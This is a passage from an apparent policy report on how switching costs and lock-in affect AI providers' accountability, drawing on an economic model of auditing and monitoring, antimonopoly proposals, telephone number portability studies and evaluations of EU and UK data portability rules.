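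This result depends on strong competition at the start. If only one provider has a suitable model in the first year, it doesn't need to offer the discount, and the customer pays more overall. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that firms can also compete harder for customers they will later lock in than they would if their products were compatible, which could leave customers better off. We can't tell from theory alone whether lock-in raises prices on average, and the best evidence comes from telephone markets.

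Lock-in also affects which firms can enter. Suppose a large provider has 900 captive customers who each pay $130 a year, and it must charge everyone the same price. Cutting the price to $100 to attract new customers would lose it $27,000 a year, so it may leave new customers to a small entrant. But an entrant that wants the 900 existing customers must undercut the large provider by more than $30. This is consistent with Farrell and Klemperer's conclusion that switching costs can encourage small-scale entry but discourage firms from competing for each other's existing customers. They think firms, especially dominant ones, probably make their products incompatible too often, and they favour policies that promote compatibility.

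A $30 discount makes up for a later $30 overcharge, but discounts are less useful when a provider cuts its safety spending after customers are locked in. Customers would have to foresee the cut and demand a discount large enough to cover the damage, and people outside the contract would still not be compensated. Customers could write precautions into the contract, but they would then need evidence that the provider had broken it.

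### A model of monitoring and evidence

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, ask why AI products can keep causing harm even when their providers produce all the required documents. Their model has one provider, one deployer and a regulator that needs evidence to punish the provider. The switching cost is s, and the provider's effort to reduce harm is e.

The provider moves first. It chooses its auditability, t, which is how easily others can examine its system, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also chooses its mitigation, e, which reduces the chance of harm from θ to θ − e. The deployer sees both choices and buys the system only if t reaches a minimum, t̄, that procurement rules lay down. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. Evidence that the regulator can use appears with probability

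p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm),

where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring contribute. Both make evidence more likely, but each further increase adds less.

If harm occurs, the deployer loses κ. With evidence, it can recover part of this loss. The recoverable fraction is δ without lock-in and δ/(1 + s) with it, so a switching cost of 1 halves the deployer's recourse and a switching cost of 9 leaves a tenth. The deployer increases its monitoring until a little more would cost as much as it could expect to recover:

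kₘm = κ(θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × β exp(−αt − βm),

where kₘ sets the cost of monitoring. A higher s makes the right-hand side smaller, so a captive deployer monitors less.

The provider pays for its own auditability and mitigation and faces an expected penalty of λF(θ − e)(p + Δ). Here λF is the size of the penalty, and Δ stands for independent auditors who don't need the provider's permission or the deployer's help. The provider stops at the minimum auditability, t̄. Going further would cost money and create more evidence against it, and it has already secured the sale. Its mitigation is

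e = (λF/kₑ) × [1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm)/(1 + βm) + Δ],

up to a maximum of θ, where kₑ sets the cost of mitigation. Without the division by 1 + βm, the bracket would be p + Δ, the provider's exposure to penalties. The division makes the bracket larger because a safer system gives the deployer less reason to monitor, which also reduces the evidence that the regulator receives. The provider gains from mitigation in both ways.

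A higher switching cost therefore leads to less monitoring, less evidence, lower expected penalties and less mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the provider meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

In their example, θ = 0.6, t̄ = 0.2 and all the other constants except s and Δ are 1. Removing the harm completely would cost 0.6²/2 = 0.18 and prevent an expected loss of 0.6, so society would want the provider to do it. The two conditions become

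m = (0.6 − e)/(1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ, up to 0.6.

Burnat and Davidson solve the equations for s = 9 and s = 1 without auditors, and for s = 1 with an audit term of 1. The other rows of the table follow from the same equations.

| Switching cost, s | Audit term, Δ | Monitoring, m | Chance of evidence without auditors, p | Mitigation, e | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
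| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 18% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 21% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 26% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 30% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 19% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 18% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 18% | 0.60 | 0 |

Reducing the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers expected harm by 27%. Even when switching is free, harm is still half of what it is under complete lock-in, because monitoring is costly and a deployer that can leave still misses many problems.

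The 27% reduction also depends on the deployer seeing how much the provider has done to reduce harm. Almost half of the extra mitigation comes from the provider wanting to give the deployer less reason to monitor. But a deployer may be able to read the provider's documents without knowing how much safety work the provider has done. If the deployer couldn't observe mitigation at all, this motive would disappear, and expected harm would fall by only 17%, from 0.39 to 0.33.

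### What inspection adds

An audit term of about 0.42 eliminates the harm in this example, whatever the switching cost, because the provider needs an exposure of 0.6 to choose full mitigation and the minimum auditability already supplies 0.18. With no harm left, the deployer has nothing to monitor, so its ability to leave no longer matters. With an audit term of 1, harm would be zero even at s = 9, so portability does not explain the zero in the last row of the table. Even under heavy lock-in, an audit term of 0.2 leaves slightly less harm than free switching does without auditors.

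Burnat and Davidson treat p + Δ as an index of exposure, not necessarily a probability, and it exceeds 1 in the last row. But an audit term of 0.42 can be read as an increase in probability, meaning that auditors would have to raise the chance that harm leads to a penalty from 18% to 60%, a demanding standard for any inspectorate.

Larger penalties could achieve the same result. Under complete lock-in and without auditors, a penalty at least 3.3 times as large would lead the provider to remove all the harm, if it could afford to pay. Raising the minimum auditability from 0.2 to 0.92 would also be enough, if the provider still found the sale worth the extra cost. This suggests that deployers should bargain for access before they sign, while they can still choose another provider.

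Mandatory incident reports also increase mitigation. If half of all reportable incidents reach the regulator in a usable form, and reporting all of them would add 0.4 to the provider's exposure, the reporting duty has the same effect as an audit term of 0.2. Liability for actual harm has a similar effect and doesn't depend on how much of its system the provider reveals. Real liability law only approximates this. Burnat and Davidson point out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

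Auditors do better than portability partly because of how the model represents them. The audit term adds directly to the provider's exposure, costs nothing and can't be influenced by the provider, whereas portability only helps if the deployer responds by monitoring more. Real auditors may depend on the company for access or future work, and Burnat and Davidson accept that a ceremonial audit would add little to Δ. Inspectors also cost money. Compared with the case where s = 9, full mitigation lowers the total cost to society (harm plus the provider's and deployer's costs) by about 0.22, so inspection is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Reducing s to 1 saves about 0.07, before the cost of making switching easier.

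The model may also understate the value of portability because no deployer ever leaves. The switching cost only reduces the compensation a deployer can obtain, whereas the provider in the bank example could also lose the contract. If evidence of harm also cost the provider business worth 1/(1 + s), expected harm would be 0.35 at s = 9 and 0.18 at s = 1, so the same reduction in switching cost would roughly halve the harm.

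Burnat and Davidson chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to data, so a switching cost of 9 doesn't correspond to any measured amount of money or time. In their model, the provider and deployer also interact only once. In a longer relationship, the provider might take more care to protect its reputation, or both sides might settle into producing paperwork.

The model has a single provider and takes the switching cost as given, so its results are about lock-in, not the number of firms. Burnat and Davidson suggest testing their predictions where deployers change provider or where new rules give outsiders access to AI systems. They warn that simple comparisons could mislead, because the industries with the strictest oversight may also be the riskiest.

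### Harm to people who aren't customers

A deployer that can switch providers has a reason to punish failures that hurt it, but less reason to act when the harm falls on others, such as when a model helps a criminal defraud a stranger or unfairly rejects a job applicant who will never know why. In Burnat and Davidson's model, κ represents the deployer's own loss from harm. If κ is 0, the deployer doesn't monitor, and expected harm is 0.42 at every switching cost.

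A deployer monitors less when outsiders bear part of the harm, just as it does under lock-in, because its reward for monitoring depends on κ/(1 + s), where κ is its share of the harm and s is its switching cost. A deployer that can switch freely but bears only a tenth of the harm monitors as much as one that bears all of it and has a switching cost of 9. Expected harm is 0.37 in both cases. Making deployers pay for harm to outsiders would raise κ and give them a reason to use their freedom to switch on outsiders' behalf. An audit term of 0.42 still eliminates the harm, since that value doesn't depend on who bears it.

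Free switching could even make outsiders worse off. Suppose a precaution costs a deployer $10 per user, because the model answers more slowly or refuses some requests, but saves outsiders $50. A locked-in deployer may accept the loss. A deployer that can easily leave will move to a provider without the precaution, so providers will drop it to keep their customers.

Hirschman gives a reason to expect more from complaints in these cases. People sometimes find campaigning for the public interest rewarding in itself, so they may protest about a dangerous car when they would just stop buying an ugly one. In 1970 and 1971, citizens' groups ran a campaign aimed at General Motors, and students and staff took it up at universities that owned company shares. The universities generally decided to keep their shares and press managers to change. Hirschman cites research from 1971 that found such pressure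 more effective than selling. An investor who sells may be replaced by one who cares less. Similarly, a deployer that leaves a careless provider gives up its influence, while the provider keeps serving its other customers.

### The antimonopoly case and its limits

Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that market power may be partly responsible for problems such as biased or inaccurate AI. They imagine a company whose exclusive data lets it dominate the market for cancer-diagnosis software. The company can be slow to make the software more accurate because hospitals have no alternative. Similarly, a police force may keep using a biased face-recognition system if the system's maker has driven out its competitors. They don't claim that competition is sure to fix such problems, and they want it to complement direct rules on bias and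 privacy.

The argument is more convincing for the hospital than for the police force. A hospital has strong reasons to care about missed cancers. Most of the harm from a false match, however, falls on the person the police wrongly suspect, so a police force with ten systems to choose from might still pick a cheap, biased one.

Dependence can also keep evidence from regulators. Narechania and Sitaraman note that AI companies may not want to sue a firm that supplies their chips, cloud computing or models, and that businesses may be afraid to report a platform they rely on. This is one reason Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules made in advance to antitrust cases, which can take years and deal with one company at a time.

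Their most far-reaching proposal would bar cloud companies from owning businesses further down the chain, such as those that make models and applications. They compare this to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. A regulator can enforce such a ban fairly easily, because it only has to check which businesses a company is in. A milder rule would let cloud companies keep their models but require them to treat competitors equally and publish their prices. To enforce that rule, regulators would have to examine individual deals.

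Other proposals would give customers more choice or more say. A common programming interface would let an application built on an OpenAI model use one from Google instead, which would lower the switching cost in Burnat and Davidson's model. A publicly owned cloud would offer an alternative to the big companies. Cooperatives, which belong to their users, would give customers a vote, so they would rely less on threatening to leave.

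Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss licences for models that could endanger health and safety, and requirements for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Licences limit entry, and Narechania and Sitaraman recognise that screening requirements could also make it harder for new firms to compete. They don't regard all competition as beneficial either. American railways, for example, built competing lines at great expense, then fought price wars that ended in bankruptcies and mergers. But that history concerns wasted investment and provides little evidence about whether competing AI developers would neglect safety.

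Competition can also reward haste. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) recounts how AT&T, then a telephone monopoly, invented an answering machine but held it back for fear of damaging its existing business. Corrigan argues that competition makes large companies more willing to release their inventions. That helps when the invention is an answering machine, but a delay might be worthwhile for an AI model whose dangers nobody yet understands. As in the race models, a developer with close rivals would have more to lose by waiting. Corrigan also notes that too much competition can reduce innovation by lowering the profits that pay for research. Lower profits could also leave less money for safety research.

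But lock-in also gives providers an extra reason to launch before they are ready, especially while most customers have yet to choose. If customers can switch freely, winning them early is worth little, because a rival can lure them away. If switching costs each customer $30, and the provider can overcharge by $30 a year for four years, winning that customer early is worth $120. Portability would reduce the value of winning customers early, but it would also let them leave faster whenever a rival released a more capable model.

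Customers can compare speed and price themselves, but they can rarely tell which model is safer, so those who are free to leave may reward the provider that moves fastest. If independent inspectors published their results, customers who care about safety could at least choose a provider on that basis.

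## Natural experiments: telephone number portability

Theory does not settle whether lock-in raises prices, and the best evidence comes from telephone markets. Customers used to lose their number when they changed telephone company, so a business had to reprint its advertisements and a mobile user had to tell everyone the new number. Number portability lets customers keep their number when they switch. Singapore introduced it for mobile phones in 1997, and regulators in many other countries have since required it.

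Number portability lowered switching costs for a whole market at once, on a date that the telephone companies had little power to choose. Economists call this a natural experiment. It is a more reliable way to study switching costs than comparing customers who can leave easily with customers who can't, because those two groups usually differ in other ways. A large company may find it harder to leave than a small one, for example, but it also gets bulk discounts. The better studies also have a control group of services or countries that the change didn't affect. If prices fall by 10% where portability begins and by 4% in the control group, portability probably accounts for about six percentage points of the drop.

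### Toll-free calls in the United States

American businesses with toll-free 800 numbers pay for the calls they receive. From 1986, the three digits after 800 showed which long-distance company carried the call, so a business that left AT&T lost its number. On 1 May 1993, a new switching system allowed any company to serve any 800 number. The timing depended on local telephone companies, which were independent of AT&T and its rivals.

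*Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (Viard, 2007) studied 219 contracts between AT&T and large businesses from 1990 to 1994. Each contract bundled several kinds of call. Contracts without toll-free service formed the control group, because customers could always move other kinds of call to another carrier without losing a number. The analysis controlled for the cost of carrying the calls, the size of the contract and AT&T's market share. AT&T had to charge similar customers the same price, so it couldn't reserve discounts for new ones.

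After portability, the average price of a minute under these contracts fell by 4.4%. Toll-free calls made up only 31% of the average contract, and portability had no significant effect on contracts without them. If the whole 4.4% came from toll-free calls, their price fell by 4.4/0.31, or about 14%. AT&T and its competitor MCI also sold toll-free service separately, and those prices fell by about the same amount, while their prices for ordinary long-distance calls didn't change significantly. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) quotes the 4.4% as the effect on toll-free calls, which makes that effect look small.

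AT&T began cutting prices before customers could move their numbers. The regulator had committed to the new system in August 1991, and contracts signed between then and May 1993 were already cheaper. Counting the cuts before and after portability began, contracts with toll-free service became 7.8% cheaper. AT&T cut prices more on larger contracts, which suggests that its largest customers had found it hardest to switch.

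Two other changes happened on the same date, but neither explains the result well. Large customers gained the right to cancel existing AT&T contracts, but so did customers in the control group. AT&T also lost its exclusive hold on some memorable numbers, but that would not easily explain why MCI cut its prices too. A more serious limitation is that nobody has comprehensive records of how many businesses changed company, so the study shows how prices responded to the possibility of customers leaving, not how many left.

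The result is useful for the AI debate because making it easier to switch carriers lowered prices even though the market remained highly concentrated. AT&T, MCI and Sprint collected 91% of toll-free revenue when portability began. Prices also fell despite the market's fast growth, with nearly nine times as many toll-free minutes in 1999 as in 1985. In a fast-growing market, companies have more reason to discount to capture new customers who would find it hard to leave, so lower switching costs could have raised prices.

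### Mobile prices

American mobile carriers had to offer number portability from 24 November 2003. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) tracked advertised plans in large cities from January 2003 to June 2004. It spread activation fees and temporary rebates over the length of each contract to get a comparable monthly price, and controlled for the minutes included, other plan features, the city, the carrier and a steady trend over time. After portability began, prices fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract.

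This study has no untreated group, because every city got portability at once. Anything else that changed prices at the end of 2003 would look like an effect of portability. The size of the estimate also depends on which months are included. When Chen and colleagues dropped the first two months and the last one, the estimated fall shrank to 2.1%. It remained statistically significant, but the true effect could easily be less than half the headline figure. Advertised prices may also miss special offers that carriers made to keep customers who were about to leave.

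*The economic impact of wireless number portability* (Park 2011) examined the same reform by size of plan. Average prices fell by $0.19 a month (0.97%) for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.64 (4.84%) for medium plans and $10.29 (6.81%) for the largest. In an earlier version of the paper, Park suggests that carriers had been charging more to groups with high switching costs. Someone who makes many calls probably has more contacts to inform about a new number. Park, too, had no American market without portability to use as a comparison.

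It's less clear which carriers responded most. In a simple comparison, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small carriers. But a carrier may be large because its network is good, and a good network lets it keep its prices high. To account for this, they used only the differences in market share that the government's 1984 breakup of the Bell telephone monopoly could explain. The breakup created regional companies whose mobile successors later had a head start in their home territories. With this method, they found that a carrier with 18 percentage points more of a city's customers cut its prices by an extra 6.4%.

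The same estimates imply that carriers with less than about 13% of a city's customers raised their prices. That happened in Dallas, where Verizon and T-Mobile, with 10% and 9% of customers, raised prices by 12.5% and 6.2%, while the three larger carriers cut theirs. But the method assumes that the Bell companies' successors had no other reason to respond differently, and only 25 of the 164 carrier-city pairs were in a successor's home territory.

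Preliminary results in *A Steady State Approach to a Network Externality Market With Switching Costs* (Keller, Miller and Wei, 2010) suggest the opposite. In data from 52 countries, market leaders tended to cut prices less than their competitors did. This may be partly because a leader that cuts prices also earns less from its many loyal customers. A company's size alone is therefore not a reliable way to predict how it will react when its customers can leave.

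Studies outside the United States mostly find lower prices too. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) covers 47 operators in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006 and estimates that prices fell by at least 4.15%. The European Commission had required portability, so its introduction depended less on conditions in each national market. But most of the countries adopted portability within a few years of each other, which leaves a short period for comparing those that had it with those that didn't.

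*Switching Costs and Introductory Pricing in the Wireless Service Industry* uses individual customers' bills from Chile, which show what people actually paid. The average price fell by 7.2% after a 2012 reform that made phone numbers portable. The reform also let customers leave without contract restrictions, so the drop can't be attributed to portability alone.

South Korea is a less encouraging case. Lyons describes a 2005 study that compared customers' choices before and after portability and estimated that switching costs fell by more than 35%. More customers changed operator, at least among customers of the largest companies. But service fees were already falling by about 7% a year, and that rate didn't obviously change when portability arrived. Without a comparison country, we can't tell whether portability had no effect on prices or helped sustain a decline that would otherwise have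 slowed.

### How operators' profits could rise

The largest of these studies found that prices and profits rose after portability. *Out of the Trap* (Abolfathi, Fosfuri and Santamaria, 2022) followed 563 mobile operators in 178 countries from 2000 to 2017. Countries introduced portability at different times, and some never did, so the study could compare operators in countries with and without it. After portability, average monthly revenue per customer rose by about 16%. It rose by a similar amount for prepaid customers but barely changed for those on postpaid contracts. Quarterly profit rose by an average of $47 million per operator.

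Abolfathi and colleagues explain this with a model in which operators use cheap basic plans to attract customers and later sell them more profitable ones. Suppose two operators each offer a basic plan that costs nothing to supply and an advanced plan that costs $10 to supply and is worth $30 more to customers than the basic one. Everyone starts with the basic plan and later wants the advanced one. Using the less suitable operator would cost a customer up to $10 in inconvenience on the basic plan and up to $20 on the advanced plan.

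In the model, if customers can't switch operators, the basic plan costs $5 and the advanced one costs $30. The basic plan is cheap because each new customer also brings a later sale. The operators can't charge more than $30 for the advanced plan, even to captive customers, because some would stay on the basic plan instead. If switching becomes free, an operator can no longer count on the later sale and raises the basic price to $10, while the advanced price stays at $30. Customers then pay $40 in total instead of $35, and the operators keep the extra $5 as profit.

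This result may partly reflect how the study measures prices. It uses revenue per customer, which can rise even if each call becomes cheaper. If someone goes from 100 minutes a month at 20 cents each to 150 minutes at 16 cents, the price per minute falls by 20% but the monthly bill rises from $20 to $24. However, Abolfathi and colleagues found no increase in the minutes or data that prepaid customers used, so heavier use is unlikely to explain the whole rise. They also grouped countries by the year they adopted portability, from 2001 to 2014, and found a significant increase in 11 of the 14 groups.

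The estimated increase appeared only where the HHI for postpaid contracts was above roughly 2,000, the score for five firms of equal size, and it grew with concentration. The average HHI in the data was about 4,600. In Chile, operators reduced their introductory discounts after the reform, which also fits the idea that companies spend less on winning customers they can't keep.

Many AI companies also offer a free or cheap basic product and charge more for an advanced one. If they expect lock-in to repay the cost of the basic product, portability could lead them to make it less generous. The study also bears on the argument that competition leaves too little money for safety research. Abolfathi and colleagues found that operators' profits rose, but their capital spending and the share of customers with access to 4G networks did not. Higher profits may make improvements easier to pay for, but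 they don't ensure that companies will make them.

### Slow transfers and rejected requests

The right to keep a phone number when changing operators is worth less if the transfer takes weeks. Lyons compared prices in 30 countries between 1999 and 2006, measured as average revenue per minute of calls and controlling for income, traffic and past prices. In countries that required operators to transfer a number within five days, prices fell by about 8 to 9% at first and by 12 to 15% in the long run. The effect took about a year to appear. In countries with slower targets, such as Portugal (20 days) and France (30 days), prices did not change significantly.

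Lyons drew the line at five days partly to have enough countries on each side of it. Germany, with a target of six days, counts as slow. The study uses official targets because most countries didn't publish actual transfer times. Lyons also couldn't adjust for differences in the fees customers paid. Countries that required fast transfers may also have had stronger regulators in general, who could have lowered prices in other ways.

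Customers' use of number portability suggests that speed itself matters. Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, found that customers left their operators more often only where transfers were fast. In Britain, a transfer initially took 25 days on average. According to research that Lyons cites, only 12% of residential customers who changed operator in the first two years kept their numbers, compared with half of businesses. After the average fell to five days, the shares rose to about 18% of residential customers and 80% of businesses.

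Uruguay set a short time limit for transferring phone numbers, but many requests still failed. Portability began there in January 2022, with a maximum of three working days for a transfer and no charge to customers, according to the SAMENA Council, a telecommunications trade body. *Informe sobre la Portabilidad Numérica en Uruguay* (2025), from the national regulator, URSEC, counts about 555,000 requests by the end of 2024. The customer's existing operator rejected 242,656 (44%), and the administrator of the central database rejected another 107,321. There were 175,466 requests that resulted in an active transfer.

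These figures don't prove that operators obstructed their customers. URSEC gives no reasons for the rejections, some requests may have contained errors, and one person may have applied several times. But a company that can reject its own customers' requests to leave has a conflict of interest. A regulator that checks only how quickly accepted transfers go through will miss this problem.

Since September 2026, customers in Colombia have had to wait more than 30 days before returning to an operator they have just left, although they can still move to a different one. CRC, the country's communications regulator, says the wait gives them time to judge the new operator's service. It also makes it harder for the old operator to win them back immediately with a special offer. That may help smaller competitors, but customers who regret switching can't go back for a month.

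### New barriers

Companies can also replace the barrier that a regulator removes. *An Examination of Numerical Portability in Mobile Communication in Uruguay* (2025) found that operators increased the share of customers on postpaid contracts, which partly offset the fall in switching costs. A customer could keep their number but might still have to wait for a contract to end. Mobile data prices still fell, so the new barriers didn't cancel out the benefits entirely. However, a before-and-after comparison in one country can't show how quickly data prices would have fallen anyway. The paper's worldwide comparison links portability to data prices 42 to 50% lower, a far larger difference than other studies find for mobile prices. That could be because data prices respond differently, or because countries with portability differ in other ways.

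American carriers could rely on their existing contracts to discourage switching. Almost all the plans Chen and colleagues studied had one- or two-year contracts both before and after portability, and the average cancellation fee stayed at around $170. Portability therefore helped mainly customers whose contracts had ended or were about to end.

Operators in Chile cut the price of plans for calls within their own networks. Such plans reward customers for choosing the operator their friends and relatives use. If 60% of someone's calls go to customers of one operator and 20% to customers of another, a discount on calls within the network covers three times as many of their calls if they choose the first operator. The discount saves customers money, but it also favours large networks and gives people a reason to stay with their operator.

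*Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (Shi, Chiang and Rhee, 2006) examines number portability in Hong Kong. According to Abolfathi and colleagues, it shows that large operators responded with discriminatory pricing, which made the market more concentrated. This is a clear example of a policy that was meant to help smaller competitors but helped the leaders instead. Hong Kong is only one market, though, and a comparison across countries would better show how common the pattern is.

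### Where customers went

Some customers used number portability to move to better networks. Chen and colleagues compared Verizon with AT&T's mobile business. In a 2003 survey by the magazine Consumer Reports, which rated satisfaction from 0 to 100, Verizon scored highest among national carriers and AT&T scored lowest. Market shares come from household surveys and are averages across 25 cities.

| Carrier | Rating | Change in advertised prices | Share before | Share after | Cities where share fell |
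|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 72.75 | −5.6% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 8 of 25 |
| AT&T | 62.33 | −5.7% | 19.5% | 15.2% | 24 of 25 |

The two carriers cut their prices by almost the same percentage, so price changes don't explain why AT&T lost 4.2 percentage points of the market and Verizon gained 1.3. The evidence that customers left a poor network is stronger than the evidence that they chose the best one. AT&T lost share in nearly every city, but Verizon also lost share in a third of them. Without Portland, where its share jumped by 14.8 points, Verizon's average gain would be about 0.7 points. Most of AT&T's lost share must have gone to carriers other than Verizon.

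Portability may not be the only reason for AT&T's losses. In February 2004, its competitor Cingular agreed to buy the business, which could have made some customers uneasy. There was also no group of cities without portability to show how many customers AT&T would have lost anyway.

Higher-quality carriers also cut their prices less than others of a similar size. Chen and colleagues measured quality by how often customers had no service, dropped calls, static or busy circuits. A carrier near the top quarter of the quality scores cut its prices by about three percentage points less than one near the bottom quarter. Good service was therefore worth more to a carrier once customers could leave, at least in the seven months the study covers after the reform.

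However, many customers can change provider without making the market less concentrated. In the 25 American cities, the largest carrier had an average of 35.8% of customers before portability and 36.0% afterwards, although the leader changed in some cities, including Chicago and San Francisco. Competition had become more intense by some measures, but the largest carrier's average share did not show this.

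Results from cross-country studies vary. Wei and Zhu's *Pro-Competition Public Policy in Network Markets with Switching Costs* covers 218 operators in 52 countries from 2003 to 2009. After portability, smaller operators gained market share relative to larger ones, especially in markets that were growing quickly and weren't very concentrated, but large operators made more profit than before. Abolfathi and colleagues studied more countries over a longer period and found no significant effect on the HHI or the number of operators.

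In Uruguay, concentration rose when measured by subscribers but fell when measured by data traffic. This can happen if heavy users spread out across operators while lighter users gather at the leader. URSEC's records show that Claro had a net gain of about 38,000 numbers from transfers, while Movistar had a net loss of about 33,000 and Antel of about 5,000. These figures exclude people who took out a new number, so they cover only part of the change. Customer counts could also mislead for AI, because a few large deployers may account for much of a model's use.

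GSMA's *Latin America Operator Scale* (2026) cites Brazil as a concentrated market where many customers still take their numbers to another operator. GSMA represents mobile operators, which have an interest in showing that mergers do little harm, but the American data also show that concentration and frequent switching can coexist. A portability rule for AI could therefore improve customers' bargaining position without adding developers to the race.

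### From phone numbers to AI models

The telephone studies support one step in the argument that lock-in weakens accountability. When customers could leave more easily, many companies lowered their prices, and a company with poor service lost business. The studies provide much less evidence for the next step, that the threat of losing customers leads a company to fix its faults. Chen and colleagues treat network quality as fixed because carriers couldn't rebuild their networks within a few months. Abolfathi and colleagues, who had years of data, found no improvement in their rough measures of quality, capital spending and monthly data use. This is weak evidence against the idea that easier exit makes providers improve, because those measures are poor guides to dropped calls or customer service.

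These studies measured prices, profits, market shares and the quality of ordinary service, all of which matter directly to the paying customer, but none measured safety. A caller notices a dropped call immediately, whereas a deployer can rarely tell which AI model is safer. The American results therefore suggest that customers would move to AI models that are visibly faster or more reliable, but not necessarily to safer ones.

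A telephone number is also much simpler to move than an AI system. The number works the same way on the new network, and moving it largely means changing an entry in a shared database. A deployer may have written instructions for one AI model, connected it to internal software and tested the results. Another provider's model may behave differently with the same setup, so the deployer may have to repeat much of the testing, even with a perfect right to take its data away. The price effects of number portability are therefore a poor guide to what a similar rule would do for AI.

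Leaving an AI provider is in one respect easier than moving a telephone number. No American carrier could offer number portability alone, because the old and new carriers both had to take part in the transfer. A deployer can usually sign up with a second AI provider without asking the first, and can run both models side by side before deciding. A portability mandate matters most where the old provider controls something the customer needs, such as stored conversations or a customised model. In those cases, the experience with telephone numbers suggests setting a short deadline, recording why providers reject requests and watching for new contract terms that make leaving harder.

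## Policy evaluations: data portability and digital markets rules

Since 2018, lawmakers and regulators in the EU and the UK have given customers of banks, social networks, phones and cloud services rights that resemble number portability. Most of the evidence on how these rights work comes from the authorities that enforce them or from companies that stand to gain from them. Little of this evidence includes a comparison group, and the outcomes measured are use, fees and market entry, not safety.

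### Personal data and bank records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Article 20 lets people obtain the personal data they gave an organisation, in a structured, machine-readable format, and pass it to another. The first organisation must send the data directly to the second if this is technically feasible, but the second doesn't have to accept it. The right covers only data that an organisation processes automatically, under a contract or with the person's consent. Only individuals have this right, so a business can't use it to retrieve its records from a cloud provider.

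Data protection authorities count data observed about a person, such as a search history, as "provided", but not conclusions the organisation has drawn, such as a credit score. Organisations normally have one month to respond to a request. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson tested the right to data portability soon after it took effect by sending 230 requests. The replies came in various file formats, some of which did not meet the law's requirements. Their independent study shows how organisations complied, but not whether anyone changed provider.

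In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, found that only 3% of personal customers changed bank in a year. It ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to let customers share their account data with other companies and make payments through those companies, a system known as open banking. It also required the banks to fund a separate organisation to write a common technical standard, so a developer could connect to all nine in much the same way.

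Open banking launched in January 2018. It had a million users two years later and more than 15 million by July 2025, according to the organisation that runs the standard. The count can include someone twice if they have accounts at two banks. Many people use open banking to pay bills or see all their accounts in one app, so these figures don't measure how many left their bank.

The economist Tania Babina and colleagues compared countries that adopted open banking policies with countries that didn't. Investment in financial technology companies rose after adoption. In British data, small businesses that used open banking were also more likely to start borrowing from such companies. But countries where people trusted these companies were more likely to adopt the policies, so some of the investment might have come anyway. Babina and colleagues' model also implies that open banking may lead lenders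 to charge more to customers who prefer not to share their data.

### What large platforms have had to open

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) binds only companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner is large enough. In April 2026 the seven gatekeepers were Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, with 23 designated services between them. Most of the gatekeepers' duties began in March 2024. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

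The DMA's portability rules go further than the GDPR's. Gatekeepers must give users free, continuous access to their data and let them authorise other companies to receive it. For example, a user can now have Google send new search records to another company every day instead of downloading an archive once. Businesses have a similar right, so a shop that sells through Amazon can retrieve its sales figures and show them to a lender.

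Take-up has been low. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) describes the impact as "already tangible", but reports only that "thousands" of people have used the tools and that around 40 outside companies have connected to them. Even 10,000 people would be about one in 4,500 of the 45 million users that a single service usually needs to fall under the rules. Open banking reached a million users in one country over a similar period, probably because customers could immediately do something useful with it. It may also have helped that open banking had a common standard, whereas each gatekeeper designs its own interface.

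People do use their rights when a choice appears on the screen. The DMA also requires gatekeepers to ask before combining a person's data from different services. More than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% refuse in some cases. The wording and layout of the screens affect these figures, but the figures suggest that people will use a right much less if they have to look for it.

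The law has clearly changed some terms. Amazon must give businesses inside the EU free access to data, but it charges businesses outside the EU for the same access. This comparison within one company is better evidence than a before-and-after figure, but it only shows that the price changed and doesn't measure how much sellers gained.

Gatekeepers that make operating systems must also let other developers use the features available to the gatekeepers' own products. Apple received 102 requests for this access between May and December 2025, and Alphabet had received 57 public requests by March 2026. According to the companies' 2026 compliance reports, Apple had released solutions in response to 22 requests, Microsoft had released seven solutions and Alphabet had released none. Each request counts equally, whether it concerns an alarm clock or wireless payments, and a company may have good reasons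 to refuse some. In March 2024, Meta published terms for other messaging services to connect to WhatsApp. The first two integrations, with BirdyChat and Haiket, launched in November 2025.

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the Digital Markets Act has made digital markets fairer and more contestable. The Commission, which proposed and enforces the law, evaluated it after two years. The review argues that separate competition cases would have taken longer and cost more, but it doesn't compare the EU with similar markets elsewhere. By the time of the review, the Commission had opened seven investigations into possible breaches. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, one had closed after Apple changed its practices, and four were still open.

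### Choice screens and browsers

Under the DMA, Apple and Google must show many phone users a list of browsers in random order and let them pick a default. Aloha reported 250% more new users, and Opera reported that its number of new EU users on iPhones grew by 164%. Mozilla reported that daily users of Firefox on iPhones doubled in Germany and France.

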